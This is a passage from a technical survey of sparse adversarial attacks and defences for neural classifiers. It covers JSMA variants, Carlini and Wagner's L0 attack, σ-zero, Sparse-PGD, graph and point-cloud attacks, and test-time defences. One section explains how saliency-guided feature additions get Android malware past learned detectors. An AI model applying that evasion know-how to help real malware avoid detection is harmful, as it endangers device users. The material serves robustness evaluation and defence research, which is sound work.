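| CIFAR-10, success rate | 84.91% | 94.99% | 96.96% |
| CIFAR-10, features changed | 46.13 | 38.82 | 37.45 |

The averages cover only successful attacks. The new attacks also succeed on some images where the original fails, and these are presumably harder, so the averages may understate how many fewer changes the new attacks need.

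The new maps' advantage over the original attack depends on the network. In Combey and colleagues' tests on MNIST, the original attack succeeded 87% of the time, well below the 97% that Papernot and colleagues reported. Combey and colleagues attribute the difference to their own network being more accurate. On a less accurate network, the original succeeded in 96.7% of attacks and the new versions in more than 99.5%, a gain of about 3 percentage points, compared with about 10 on the more accurate network.

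Attacking 1,000 MNIST images one at a time took 3,964 seconds with the original attack, 3,092 with the weighted version and 2,797 with the Taylor version. Each step takes about the same time in all three, so the variants are faster because they take fewer steps. When the images ran together in one batch, all three attacks took about 250 seconds, because a batch finishes only when its slowest image does.

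The choice of attack can also make a defence look stronger than it is. Combey and colleagues added 20,000 JSMA images to a network's training set and attacked the network again. The original JSMA succeeded 77.94% of the time and Taylor JSMA 85.08%, a difference that a defender who trained and tested with only the original would have missed.

For attacks that accept any wrong answer, they compared six methods on 1,000 photographs of traffic signs from 43 classes:

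| Attack | Success rate | Features changed | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-targeted JSMA | 91.35% | 20.66 | 3,604 |
| Non-targeted weighted JSMA | 95.31% | 17.63 | 760 |
| Non-targeted Taylor JSMA | 96.87% | 15.86 | 660 |
| Maximal JSMA | 98.44% | 18.99 | 7,470 |
| Maximal weighted JSMA | 99.37% | 15.52 | 6,302 |
| Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack | 97.81% | 13.56 | 260,751 |

Non-targeted Taylor JSMA ran more than five times as fast as non-targeted JSMA. Based on the averages and failure rates, the slower attack took only about 14 steps per image and the faster one about 10, so fewer steps cannot explain most of the speedup. Differences in the code probably account for the rest. The attack in the last row is by far the slowest, at about three days, but it changes the fewest features.

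### Starting with every pixel and removing the least useful

JSMA starts with no changed pixels and changes two more at a time, while Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack starts by letting every pixel change and then narrows the set of pixels it can change.

The core of the method is their L2 attack, which looks for a short change δ that reaches the target by minimising

‖δ‖² + c × max( highest other logit − target logit, 0 )

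The first term keeps the change small. The second is positive until the target class has the highest score, then drops to zero, so the search stops trying to raise that score further. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. The L0 attack starts with c very low and doubles it until the L2 attack succeeds.

The full attack repeats three steps:

1. Run the L2 attack on the pixels that are still free to change.
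2. For each free pixel, multiply its change by the gradient of the second term, which estimates how much that pixel helped to reach the target.
3. Return the least helpful pixel to its original value and fix it there.

The procedure stops when the L2 attack can no longer reach the target, and it returns the last successful image. Each run of the L2 attack starts from the previous solution, which avoids most of the computation. Carlini and Wagner found that ranking pixels only by the size of their change, a simpler method, left 1.5 times as many changed pixels.

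Unlike JSMA, the attack recalculates the change to each remaining pixel after every removal. It is still greedy because it never frees a pixel once it has fixed it, so the final set of changed pixels may not be the smallest possible.

On MNIST, the attack changed 16 pixels on average for a random target, about a third as many as the better version of JSMA. On CIFAR-10, it changed 13, less than a quarter as many as the better version of JSMA. It reached every target on ImageNet, changing 48 pixels on average to produce any wrong class, 410 for a random target and 5,200 for the least likely one. JSMA was impractical on ImageNet because of its pair search, although the probability version could in principle avoid that search by sorting.

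Estimates of the attack's running time vary widely. Carlini and Wagner estimated that their attacks were 2 to 10 times slower than their optimised JSMA code. They declined to publish exact times because some of the programs ran many attacks in parallel and others did not. Combey and colleagues needed about an hour and a half to attack one CIFAR-10 image for all nine targets, compared with 100 seconds with their own attacks.

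### How defensive distillation defeated weak attacks

Defensive distillation trains two networks with the same architecture. During training, the softmax divides the logits by a constant called the temperature, often 100, which makes the probabilities less extreme. The second network learns from the first one's probabilities instead of the correct labels. After training, the temperature returns to 1.

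In the original experiments on MNIST, raising the distillation temperature cut JSMA's success rate from 91% at temperature 1 to 24% at 5 and 0.5% at 100, but the decision boundary hardly moved. During training at temperature 100, the distilled network's logits are divided by 100, so it learns to make them about 100 times larger. After training, the division stops, so the softmax receives the full logits and the probabilities' derivatives round to zero. Carlini and Wagner measured the average total size of the logits at 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482 on a distilled one.

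Carlini and Wagner showed that defensive distillation only appeared to protect networks. Their L0 attack still succeeded on every image and changed only a few more pixels than on an ordinary network, 19 instead of 16 on MNIST and 15 instead of 13 on CIFAR-10. With their L2 attack, the distance to the nearest adversarial example had almost no correlation with distillation temperature (−0.05). They also made adversarial images on an ordinary network, requiring the target class's logit to exceed the others by a set margin. When the margin was wide enough, nearly all of these images also fooled the distilled network.

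In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) broke defensive distillation by repairing an existing attack. They shrank the inputs to the softmax and made two other minor changes. The attack then succeeded on 96.4% of MNIST images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average.

Researchers disagree about whether the logit version of JSMA needs repair. Carlini and Wagner reported that it failed on distilled networks, because larger logits magnify the error of giving unlikely classes equal weight. Wiyatno and Xu found that it always succeeded when it raised pixel values at distillation temperature 100, and that on MNIST it changed fewer pixels (37.1) than at temperature 1 (52.0). They noted the contradiction but did not explain it. For the probability version, they found success rates between 0.1% and 4.5%, which matched the earlier results.

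### σ-zero: the fewest changed values

Gradient descent cannot minimise the number of changed values directly, because a count jumps from 0 to 1 and is flat everywhere else. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replaced it with a smooth approximation:

count ≈ Σ δ² / (δ² + σ), with σ = 0.001

The attack counts a change of 0.5 to one input value as 0.996, a change of 0.01 as 0.09 and no change as zero. It minimises the total count, divided by the number of input values, plus a penalty. The penalty is the margin plus 1 while the network is right and zero once it is wrong.

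Each of its 1,000 iterations has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient and scale it so that its largest entry is 1 or −1.
2. Take a step that lowers the objective, keeping every input value between 0 and 1.
3. Reset to zero every change smaller than a threshold, which starts at 0.3.
4. If the network is now wrong, save the image if it has the fewest changes so far, and raise the threshold. Otherwise, lower the threshold.

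The third step matters most for sparsity. When Cinà and colleagues left it out, the smooth count produced tiny changes to every input value. The fourth step lets the attack restore changes it removed too early, which neither JSMA nor Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack can do.

Cinà and colleagues compared σ-zero with eleven other sparse attacks. The strongest rivals were Fast Minimum Norm, which is quick, and a version of the Brendel and Bethge attack that starts from an image the network already gets wrong and moves along the decision boundary towards the original. Each cell below gives the median number of changed values, followed by the seconds per image:

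| Network | Fast Minimum Norm | Brendel and Bethge | σ-zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained against L-infinity attacks | 26; 0.59 | 16; 4.68 | 11; 0.73 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L1 attacks | 52; 0.24 | 34; 5.28 | 32; 0.43 |
| ImageNet, ordinary training | 12; 0.73 | 7; 231.67 | 5; 1.18 |
| ImageNet, trained against L-infinity attacks | 58; 4.28 | 31; 178.06 | 23; 5.72 |

On the second network, σ-zero barely improved on Brendel and Bethge's result but took a twelfth of the time. The eleven attacks compared with σ-zero did not include JSMA or Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack, so these figures do not show how much it improves on either.

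The numbers count input values, not pixels, so changing all three colour channels of a pixel counts as three.

### Attacks with a fixed number of pixels

To measure robust accuracy, a tester needs an attack that works within a fixed budget. *Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) adapts PGD to this task by splitting the change into a new colour for every pixel and a mask that selects the allowed number of pixels. Ordinary PGD steps update the colours. Gradient steps also update a continuous score for each pixel, and the mask selects the pixels with the highest scores.

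Small changes in the scores often leave the mask unchanged, so the search can get stuck. If the mask stays the same for three iterations in a row, Sparse-PGD draws new scores at random. One of its two versions updates only the colours of pixels in the mask, while the other updates every pixel's colour so that a pixel has a useful colour when it enters the mask.

Zhong and Liu combined Sparse-PGD with a black-box attack called Sparse-RS, which randomly swaps which pixels it perturbs, gives the new ones random extreme colours and keeps the change only if the loss improves. The combination, Sparse-AutoAttack, became the usual test for sparse robustness. It counts an image as broken if any of its attacks succeeds.

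The newest of these attacks, Gradient-guided Random Search, dates from November 2026 and merges the two approaches. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) describes it as a search that begins with a random set of changed pixels, as many as the budget allows, and then repeats these steps:

1. Use the gradient to estimate how much each unchanged pixel could lower the margin and how much each changed pixel already contributes.
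2. Pick pixels to add and drop at random, favouring promising additions and unhelpful current pixels.
3. Set each colour channel of the new pixels to 0 or 1, whichever the gradient favours.
4. Run the network, and keep the swap only if the margin has fallen.

Until a swap succeeds, the attack does not propose the same pixel twice.

The last step addresses a weakness that JSMA shares, which is that the gradient poorly predicts the effect of a full-sized change. The correlation between the predicted and actual effects of adding a pixel was only 0.10 to 0.28 on nine adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, and −0.21 to 0.04 on ImageNet. When the attack kept every swap, as JSMA keeps every change, the share of images on which it failed rose by 9 to 29 percentage points.

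Relying on a single saliency map is even less effective. GreedyPixel ranks the pixels only once, on the clean image. On the same nine networks, it failed on 48% to 69% of images, while the new attack failed on 3% to 12%.

The table gives robust accuracy after 10,000 iterations, so lower numbers mean stronger attacks:

| Network and pixel limit | σ-zero | Better version of Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack | Gradient-guided Random Search |
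|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training, 5 pixels | 26.7% | 8.7% | 6.8% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L-infinity attacks, 20 pixels | 18.8% | 8.7% | 5.8% | 5.2% | 3.1% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L2 attacks, 20 pixels | 26.9% | 5.8% | 10.9% | 4.7% | 6.4% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against Sparse-PGD, 20 pixels | 85.8% | 80.5% | 61.4% | 61.3% | 58.0% |
| ImageNet, trained against L-infinity attacks, 50 pixels | 37.2% | 30.5% | 40.3% | 28.4% | 26.4% |

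The new attack was significantly stronger than Sparse-AutoAttack in eight of 18 main tests and significantly weaker in one, shown in the third row here. It took 138 to 166 seconds per 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, while running all three members of Sparse-AutoAttack in full took 527 to 699 seconds.

σ-zero does badly in this table, yet Cinà and colleagues had found it ahead of fixed-budget attacks in 17 of 18 comparisons. The units probably explain much of the difference. Under a limit on pixels, changing all three colour channels costs no more than changing one, but σ-zero tries to avoid the extra two. Cinà and colleagues also gave the attacks 1,000 iterations (2,000 for Sparse-RS) rather than 10,000, which favours a method that converges quickly.

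### Which attack to use

| Purpose of the test | Suitable attack |
|---|---|
| Comparing with published JSMA results | Original JSMA, with the same output layer, step size and limit |
| Quick targeted attacks on small images | Taylor JSMA |
| Targeted attacks with as few pixels as possible | Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack |
| Fewest changed values for any wrong answer | σ-zero |
| Robust accuracy at a fixed number of pixels | Gradient-guided Random Search together with Sparse-AutoAttack |
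| Scores available but no gradients | Sparse-RS |

It is worth running both recommended attacks when measuring robust accuracy because they fail on different images. On the CIFAR-10 network trained against Sparse-PGD, 58.0% of images survived one attack and 61.3% survived the other, but only 56.3% survived both. None of these attacks will work without modification if the attacker sees only the predicted labels. *SegPAR* (2026) develops a sparse attack for that setting, aimed at models that label every region of an image.

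### Signs that an attack has failed for technical reasons

The simplest check of an attack is to remove the limit on changes. An attacker who may change every pixel can replace the image with one from another class, so the success rate should reach 100%. In Cinà and colleagues' tests, the standard Brendel and Bethge attack reached only 14.7% on one CIFAR-10 network without a limit, because it often failed to find a starting point. Starting it from an image the network already misclassified raised the rate to 100%.

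A very low success rate combined with very small changes is also suspicious. On distilled MNIST networks, the probability version of JSMA succeeded 0.1% of the time, and its successful attacks changed 2.6 pixels on average, because only images right beside the boundary had usable derivatives. A tester who sees this pattern should count how many derivatives are exactly zero, then either switch to logits or divide the logits by a constant.

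White-box attacks have more information than black-box ones and should normally do at least as well, so a black-box attack that does much better suggests that the gradients are misleading. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) reports such a gap. On a CIFAR-100 network trained against sparse attacks, robust accuracy was 56.8% under the better version of Sparse-PGD but 41.6% under Sparse-RS, which uses no gradients. On a network trained with a faster method that smooths the loss, robust accuracy was almost the same under the two attacks, at 54.4% and 54.3%. A transfer attack that succeeds where a direct one fails also suggests misleading gradients.

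An attack can pass all these checks and still miss an adversarial example. Proving that none exists requires covering every allowed choice of pixels, which verification methods such as *FocusBranch* (2026) aim to do. *FocusBranch* splits the possible choices into groups and tries to rule out whole groups at once.

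## Attacking malware detectors, graphs and 3D point clouds

An attacker can change a pixel's brightness slightly, but many other kinds of input allow only all-or-nothing changes, such as adding or removing a permission request in an Android app, a citation between two papers, or a point in a laser scan. Saliency maps still work on these inputs, but the attacker has to exclude forbidden changes and allow for larger errors when using derivatives to estimate a change's effect.

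### Permitted changes and jumps from 0 to 1

An attacker trying to get a malicious app past a malware detector has to keep the malicious code, so they score only the permitted changes, which may not be enough to change the class. Suppose the features in the three-feature example can only be 0 or 1, and the input is (1, 0, 0). The score is then 2 − 0.6 = 1.4. Setting a to 0 lowers the score to −0.6 and changes the class. If the attacker can only change 0s to 1s, the only useful change is setting b to 1, which lowers the score to 0.4 and doesn't change the class.

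Derivatives describe small changes, so they can be a very poor guide to the effect of switching a feature from 0 to 1. For example, if a unit in a network outputs ReLU(x − 0.5), switching x from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.5, but the derivative at x = 0 is zero, so a saliency map would rank the feature as useless. An attacker modifying an image could take a smaller step and recompute the map, but a yes-or-no feature has no valid value between 0 and 1.

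### Malware detectors: adding features without removing any

Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016) adapted JSMA to Android malware in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*. They used DREBIN, a collection of 123,453 benign and 5,560 malicious apps. DREBIN describes each app by 545,333 yes-or-no features, such as whether it requests a particular permission or has a particular web address in its code. A typical app has only a few dozen of these features.

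Their attack could only add features, and only ones that would not interfere with the rest of the app. At each step, it differentiated the probability of the benign class, switched on the permitted feature with the largest positive derivative and recomputed the map. Because it used probabilities, it did not need JSMA's separate check on the other classes. The attack stopped when the network classified the app as benign, when no permitted feature had a positive derivative or after 20 additions. Malicious apps in DREBIN have 62 features on average, so adding 20 to an average one would still leave it within the normal range.

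Grosse and colleagues trained networks with many architectures. The table shows the network that was easiest to fool, one with the architecture they used for most of their later tests, and the one that was hardest to fool. The evasion rate covers only malware that the network had detected before the attack.

| Units in the two hidden layers | Malware missed before the attack | Evasion rate | Average features added |
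|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 7.3% | 84% | 11.5 |
| 200 and 200 | 9.7% | 63% | 14.5 |
| 200 and 10 | 10.8% | 35% | 17.8 |

They found no rule linking a network's shape to its resistance to attack. They then tried three kinds of defence on networks with two layers of 200 units.

Reducing the number of features usually made the detector easier to evade. Training a network only on the types of feature that the attack could change raised the evasion rate from about 62% to as much as 99%. With fewer features, each one has more influence on the result, so the attacker needs fewer changes.

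Defensive distillation cut the evasion rate to 38.5% in the best case, but the distilled networks missed more malware even without an attack. The result may also overstate the defence's effectiveness, because the attack relied on derivatives of the output probabilities, and these derivatives can vanish on a distilled network.

Retraining on adversarial examples had a small and erratic effect. Adding 100 of them lowered one network's evasion rate from 73% to 67%, but adding 250 raised it to 79%. A network with the same shape and training mix had a 63% evasion rate in the main experiment without any retraining, so differences of this size may be chance variation between training runs. More generally, *REPLICANT* (2026) finds that the protection from adversarial training weakens as attackers gain capabilities that the defender did not train against.

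### A detector that additions cannot fool

Grosse and colleagues' network has become a standard baseline, and it does no better on recent apps. In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) trained it on Google Play apps from 2021, updated it every month and tested it on apps from July 2022 to December 2024. Their attacks could add up to 100 fragments taken from benign apps, and each fragment could add several features, so the limit was much looser than 20 features. With full knowledge of the network, an attack got 100% of the detected malware past it. Adding fragments at random, with no knowledge of the network and no saliency map, got 49.5% past it.

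Herzog and colleagues trace the weakness to the network's first layer, which adds up a set of weights for each feature present, so enough benign features can outweigh the malicious ones. A monotone detector prevents this because adding a feature can never lower its malware score. In the three-feature example, b's weight of −1 would have to be replaced with zero or a positive number, and an attacker who can only add features would then have no useful change to make.

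None of the five attacks they tried ever evaded a monotone detector. The drawback is that such a detector cannot treat any feature as a sign that an app is harmless. Herzog and colleagues measured the cost with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged apps that are malicious with the share of malicious apps that the detector flags:

| Detector | F1 without an attack | Evasion by the full-knowledge attack |
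|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues' network | 37.5% | 100% |
| The same network with no negative weights | 13.1% | 0% |
| MalSets without its monotone final layer | 48.1% | 96.5% |
| MalSets | 38.4% | 0% |

MalSets, their own design, processes each feature separately and keeps the largest value in each internal channel instead of the sum. An added feature can raise a channel but never lower it, so only the final layer needs non-negative weights. MalSets also reads features as text, so it can use features that did not exist when it was trained. It detects malware about as well as the original network and resists every attack that only adds features, but this guarantee does not cover attackers who remove or disguise malicious features.

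### Whether the altered apps still work

Grosse and colleagues changed lists of features and argued that, given the type of change, the real apps would keep working. Herzog and colleagues used fragments from earlier work on real apps, but calculated in advance how the fragments would affect the feature lists. An evasion rate of 100% therefore does not mean that every altered app would run.

Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) found in *DroidBreaker* that many apps altered with earlier tools no longer behaved as before, although basic installation tests had suggested that they worked. *Tarallo* (2025) used gradients to alter malware that detectors judge by its behaviour, and reports that the malware kept its original function in 89% of cases.

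*DeepTrust* (2025) describes a competition with separate tracks for altered feature lists and altered apps. Detectors must first keep false alarms to 1% or less, so an entrant can't score well by flagging everything. The feature-list track allows 25, 50 or 100 changed features and the app track allows up to 100, whereas Grosse and colleagues allowed 20.

### Graphs: averaging the gradient over the whole jump

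In a citation graph, each node is a paper and each edge is a citation. A graph convolutional network predicts a paper's topic by combining the words in the paper with those in its neighbours. The usual version has two layers, so papers up to two steps away affect the result. An attacker can change a word feature or add or remove an edge, and each change flips a value between 0 and 1.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, replaced the plain gradient with integrated gradients, a method first used to explain the predictions of image classifiers. It averages the derivative at several points along the path between 0 and 1:

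score of a flip ≈ (1/m) × Σ ∂F/∂x, taken at x = 1/m, 2/m, …, 1

Here F is the network's output for the current class, x is the edge or feature, and m is the number of steps. For ReLU(x − 0.5), the derivative at zero is 0, but the output rises by 0.5 as x goes from 0 to 1. With five steps, the derivatives are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, which average 0.6. With 25 steps, the average is 0.52. Wu and colleagues used 20 steps in one comparison and recommend more for nodes with a small margin.

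The exact method flips each possible edge in turn and reruns the network. A graph with 2,708 nodes has about 3.7 million possible edges, so this would take millions of runs, while integrated gradients score all the edges together in m backward passes. These scores are approximate because all the edges change at once along the path, which runs from an empty graph to the current one when scoring removals, and between the current graph and a fully connected one when scoring additions. An edge's score is therefore its share of a joint change, and may differ from the effect of flipping it alone. On one example graph, Wu and colleagues found that the scores closely matched those from the exact method, whereas plain gradients gave some importance to almost every edge.

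Their attack, IG-JSMA, computes the scores once, sorts them and works down the list, without JSMA's recalculation after each change. (The published pseudocode compares the best edge with the best feature and then flips the lower-scoring of the two, which must be a slip.) They compared it with ordinary JSMA on 100 random nodes from each of three graphs. The figures are the share of nodes that the network still classified correctly:

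| Graph | JSMA with plain gradients | JSMA with integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML (papers) | 4% | 0% |
| Citeseer (papers) | 6% | 1% |
| Polblogs (political blogs) | 4% | 1% |

Integrated gradients did better on all three, but plain gradients already fooled the network on at least 94% of the nodes. The test was therefore too easy to show how much integrated gradients would help against a more resistant network.

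Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025), in *EvA*, argue that gradient attacks find solutions far from the best because they treat edges as continuous. Their evolutionary algorithm uses no gradients and searches directly over sets of edges to change. On average, it reduced accuracy by about 11% more than the best earlier attack.

### Removing edges between dissimilar nodes

Wu and colleagues noticed that the attacks tended to change edges rather than features, and to add edges rather than remove them. A new edge brings in all of a neighbour's features, while changing a word affects only one feature. The most damaging new edges linked the target to nodes with different features and labels. In one example, the Nettack attack removed an edge between a paper and a similar neighbour, then linked the paper to two others that shared no words with it.

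This pattern suggested a defence. Before training the network, the defender deletes every edge between papers whose Jaccard similarity is zero. The Jaccard similarity of two papers is the number of words they share divided by the number of words that appear in either, so two 20-word papers that share four words have a similarity of 4/36, or about 0.11.

Wu and colleagues tested the defence on 40 nodes from each graph, including the ten the network classified most confidently and the ten it classified least confidently. They retrained the network on the altered graph each time, because the attacked nodes were part of its training graph.

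| Attack | Cora-ML, no defence | Cora-ML, with defence | Citeseer, no defence | Citeseer, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 2.5% | 62.5% | 2.5% | 82.5% |
| JSMA | 0% | 77.5% | 5% | 77.5% |
| Nettack | 2.5% | 60% | 2.5% | 77.5% |
| IG-JSMA | 0% | 75% | 2.5% | 80% |

The defence changed accuracy on unaltered graphs only slightly, from 80.9% to 80.7% on Cora-ML and from 69.5% to 69.6% on Citeseer. It added less than eight seconds to training.

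None of the attacks in the table took the defence into account, and an attacker who knows about it can avoid adding edges that it would delete. *Black-box Gradient Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) does this by only linking nodes whose similarity is above a minimum. Attackers can also add new nodes, as in *GANI* (2022), where the attack lowered the defended network's accuracy across the Cora graph from 83.6% to 78.4%, while Nettack only lowered it to 81.8%.

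Even Nettack can overcome the defence if allowed enough changes. *GJDNet* (2026) reports that the defended network's accuracy on Cora drops sharply once Nettack makes more than two changes per target. The filter can also delete useful edges, a risk that *Pruning Graphs by Adversarial Robustness Evaluation to Strengthen GNN Defenses* (2025) raises about such defences in general. The defence is least able to stop attacks restricted to edges between similar nodes, which also make the altered graph more realistic.

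### Point clouds: scoring points by moving them to the centre

A point cloud describes an object as a set of 3D coordinates on its surface. An attacker who deletes points faces the same problem as one who flips edges, since a point cannot be partly deleted. In *PointCloud Saliency Maps*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2018) instead moved points gradually towards the centre of the cloud, where a point should contribute almost nothing to the object's shape. To check this, they took 100 of the 1,024 points in each cloud and either deleted them or moved them to the centre. PointNet, a widely used classifier, gave both versions the same class in more than 95% of cases.

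They placed the centre at the median of each coordinate, so that stray points would have little influence on it. Each point's score is

s = −r² × ∂L/∂r

where r is the point's distance from the centre and L is the loss for the correct class. If moving a point inwards would raise the loss, its score is positive, which means that the point supports the correct class. A point with a negative score counts against it. One factor of r turns the slope into an estimate for the whole move to the centre, and the other gives extra weight to distant points. With a derivative of −0.2, a point at distance 0.5 scores 0.05 and a point at distance 1 scores 0.2.

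Deleting some points changes how much the others matter, so the attack works in rounds. It drops the five highest-scoring points, recomputes the centre and the saliency map, and repeats. Dropping 200 points takes 40 rounds. The paper's text describes the method correctly, but its pseudocode swaps "highest" and "lowest".

The table shows accuracy on ModelNet40, a set of computer-designed objects in 40 categories, after dropping up to 200 of 1,024 points:

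| Network | Random points | High-scoring points | Low-scoring points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 87–89% | 44.3% | 91.4% |
| PointNet++ | 88–90% | 58.5% | 91.1% |
| DGCNN | 89–91% | 64.2% | 91.3% |

Dropping high-scoring points lowers accuracy more than dropping random ones, and the gap widens as more points are dropped. PointNet was still more than 80% accurate after losing 600 random points, but almost always wrong after losing 600 of the highest-scoring ones. Dropping points chosen using PointNet also greatly reduced the accuracy of the other two networks.

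PointNet, like MalSets, keeps only the largest value in each internal channel. Few points determine those values, so losing a random point rarely matters, but an attacker can find and remove the points that do. Keeping only the largest values protects MalSets against additions, but it does not protect against such targeted deletions.

The dropped points tend to form clusters, such as the base of a lamp, and Zheng and colleagues note that people also mistook some of the remaining shapes for other objects, so not all of these errors reflect a flaw in the network. Such cases show that the map highlights the important parts of an object, but they are not adversarial examples in the usual sense.

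Newer attacks move points instead of deleting them, which can keep the object recognisable. *Less Is More* (2025) selects points that are effective when moved together, much as JSMA selects pairs of pixels, and succeeds almost 90% of the time by moving only two points. *Topo-ADV* (2026) reports a 100% success rate against PointNet and DGCNN with little distortion of the shape.

These attacks can also work on physical objects. In *Less Is More*, the researchers attached 3D-printed patches to printed objects, rescanned them and gave the new scans to the classifier. *Cage-Based Deformation for Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attack* (2025) describes a similar test with whole printed objects. It also showed ten people the results of five attacks on each of 100 samples and asked them to choose the most plausible, and they consistently favoured the paper's own attack. This shows that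 its shapes look more plausible than those of the other four attacks, but people might still notice something wrong with them.

### Dropping the points that count against the prediction

Unlike the attack, dropping low-scoring points slightly raised accuracy on all three networks and corrected some predictions that had been wrong on the full cloud. The removed points were scattered over the object, so dropping them looked like removing noise. Rounds after the first added little.

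Zheng and colleagues computed the scores from the loss for the correct class, so these gains depend on information that a defender would not have for a new object. A defender could use the predicted class instead and drop the points that count against it, but this should strengthen the prediction whether it is right or wrong.

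## Defences that strengthen the model's current prediction

Dropping the points that count against a point-cloud classifier's prediction raises the classifier's confidence in that prediction. Image defences can do the same by computing a saliency map for the predicted class and changing pixels in the direction that raises that class's score. These are test-time defences, meaning they change the input or the model during prediction. They need no retraining, so a defender can add one to an existing classifier, known as the static model.

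### Saliency Adversarial Defense

Saliency Adversarial Defense has two steps. It adds a scaled saliency map to the input, then re-estimates the network's batch-normalisation statistics, which are averages that the network uses to rescale its internal values. Adding the map moves the data, while re-estimating the statistics moves the decision boundary. (The similarly named *SAD* (2020) is a different method, which uses saliency to clean noise out of images.)

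A linear classifier shows what adding the map does. If the score is s(x) = w·x + b, the saliency map is the weight vector w, and adding λ times the map gives

s(x + λw) = s(x) + λ‖w‖²

In the three-feature example, ‖w‖² is 4 + 1 + 0.25 = 5.25. With λ = 0.1, the features change by (0.2, −0.1, 0.05) and the score rises by 0.525, from 0.4 to 0.925. For an input with a negative score, the defender subtracts the map instead, and the score falls by 0.525.

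The score therefore always moves away from zero, and no input changes class. If the defender instead added the map to every input regardless of its predicted class, scores between −0.525 and 0 would become positive. This would correct the predictions for some attacked inputs but misclassify any inputs in that range that truly belong to the negative class.

### Moving the boundary with batch normalisation

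Batch normalisation keeps a network's internal values on a steady scale. For an internal value h, it computes

output = scale × (h − mean) / standard deviation + shift

The network learns the scale and shift during training. It computes the mean and standard deviation from each training batch, but at test time it normally uses fixed averages saved from training. Re-estimating the statistics means replacing these saved averages with values computed from the test inputs.

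If the sign of the output decides the class, the boundary lies at

h = mean − shift × standard deviation / scale

New batch statistics can move the boundary without changing the learned weights. Suppose the example's score passes through a normalisation step with scale 1 and shift 0, so the boundary lies at the batch mean. The table shows a batch of four inputs. An attacker changes each feature of the first input by 0.15, which lowers its score by 0.15 × 3.5 = 0.525. In the last column, the defender also adds or subtracts 0.1 times the saliency map.

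| | Clean | After the attack | After the attack and the added map |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input's score | 0.4 | −0.125 | −0.65 |
| Second input's score | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.125 |
| Third and fourth inputs' scores | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.025 |
| Batch mean | 0 | −0.131 | −0.394 |
| First input's score minus the mean | 0.4 | 0.006 | −0.256 |

With the saved mean of 0, the attacked input is on the wrong side of the boundary. Re-estimating the mean moves the boundary to −0.131, just far enough to put the input back in its correct class. Adding the saliency map first prevents this correction because it pushes the input further than the boundary moves.

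Re-estimation can also shrink the margins that the added map widened. If half of a batch scores 0.5 and the other half −0.5, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the normalised scores are 1 and −1. If the map moves every score 0.525 further from zero, the scores become 1.025 and −1.025, but the standard deviation also rises to 1.025, so the normalised scores are still 1 and −1.

Another risk is that each prediction now depends on the other inputs in the batch. Four clean inputs from the same class, with scores of 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, have a mean of 0.7, so the first two would change class. The effect is less abrupt in real networks because they normalise many internal channels instead of the final score. However, an attacker who controls several inputs in a batch can still influence the batch's statistics.

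Nandy, Saha and colleagues (2021) found in *Covariate Shift Adaptation for Adversarially Robust Classifier* that re-estimating the statistics at test time makes adversarially trained models significantly more robust to random perturbations, such as Gaussian noise. Random noise is not designed to push inputs across the decision boundary, so this result is only weak evidence about deliberate attacks. Tests of Saliency Adversarial Defense should measure its two steps separately, because in the linear case only re-estimation can correct a predicted label.

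### The anti-adversary layer

Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries*, use several small steps instead of a single addition, and leave the network's statistics alone. Their anti-adversary layer sits in front of a trained classifier and runs PGD's update in reverse. For an input x, it works as follows:

1. Classify x and record the predicted class, ŷ.
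2. Start with a change γ of zero for every pixel.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss for class ŷ at x + γ.
4. Update the change: γ ← γ − α · sign(∇L).
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the layer has made K updates.
6. Classify x + γ and return the result.

The loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the predicted class's probability, so lowering it makes the classifier more confident in ŷ. In most experiments, Alfarra and colleagues used K = 2 steps of size α = 0.15. The algorithm has no projection step, so a pixel on the 0-to-1 scale can move by up to 0.3, almost ten times the 8/255 that the attacker is allowed in the standard CIFAR-10 test.

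The layer needs K + 1 forward passes and K backward passes, which is three forward and two backward at the usual setting of K = 2. The static model needs only one forward pass. Alfarra and colleagues describe the added computation as marginal. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) measured an eightfold increase in running time, although the published code included one unnecessary forward pass.

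### Why strengthening a wrong answer cannot correct it

In the three-feature example, a single step of the layer with α = 0.15 changes the score by 0.525 in the direction of the predicted class. The result depends on whether the attacker has already crossed the boundary:

| | Features (a, b, c) | Score | After one step of the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean input | (0.6, 0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.925 |
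| After an attack of 0.10 per feature | (0.5, 0.5, 0.3) | 0.05 | 0.575 |
| After an attack of 0.15 per feature | (0.45, 0.55, 0.25) | −0.125 | −0.65 |

In the second row, the layer more than reverses the damage, but the model still classified that input correctly despite the attack. In the third row, the attack has changed the prediction, so the layer raises the score of the wrong class. This moves the features to (0.3, 0.7, 0.1), twice as far from the original as the attack alone had moved them.

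More steps or a better optimiser would not help, because the layer uses the static model's label to choose its direction. As long as its steps raise the confidence in that label, the label stays the same. The defended classifier then has the same decision boundary as the static model, so the smallest successful attack is also the same size, still about 0.114 per feature in the example.

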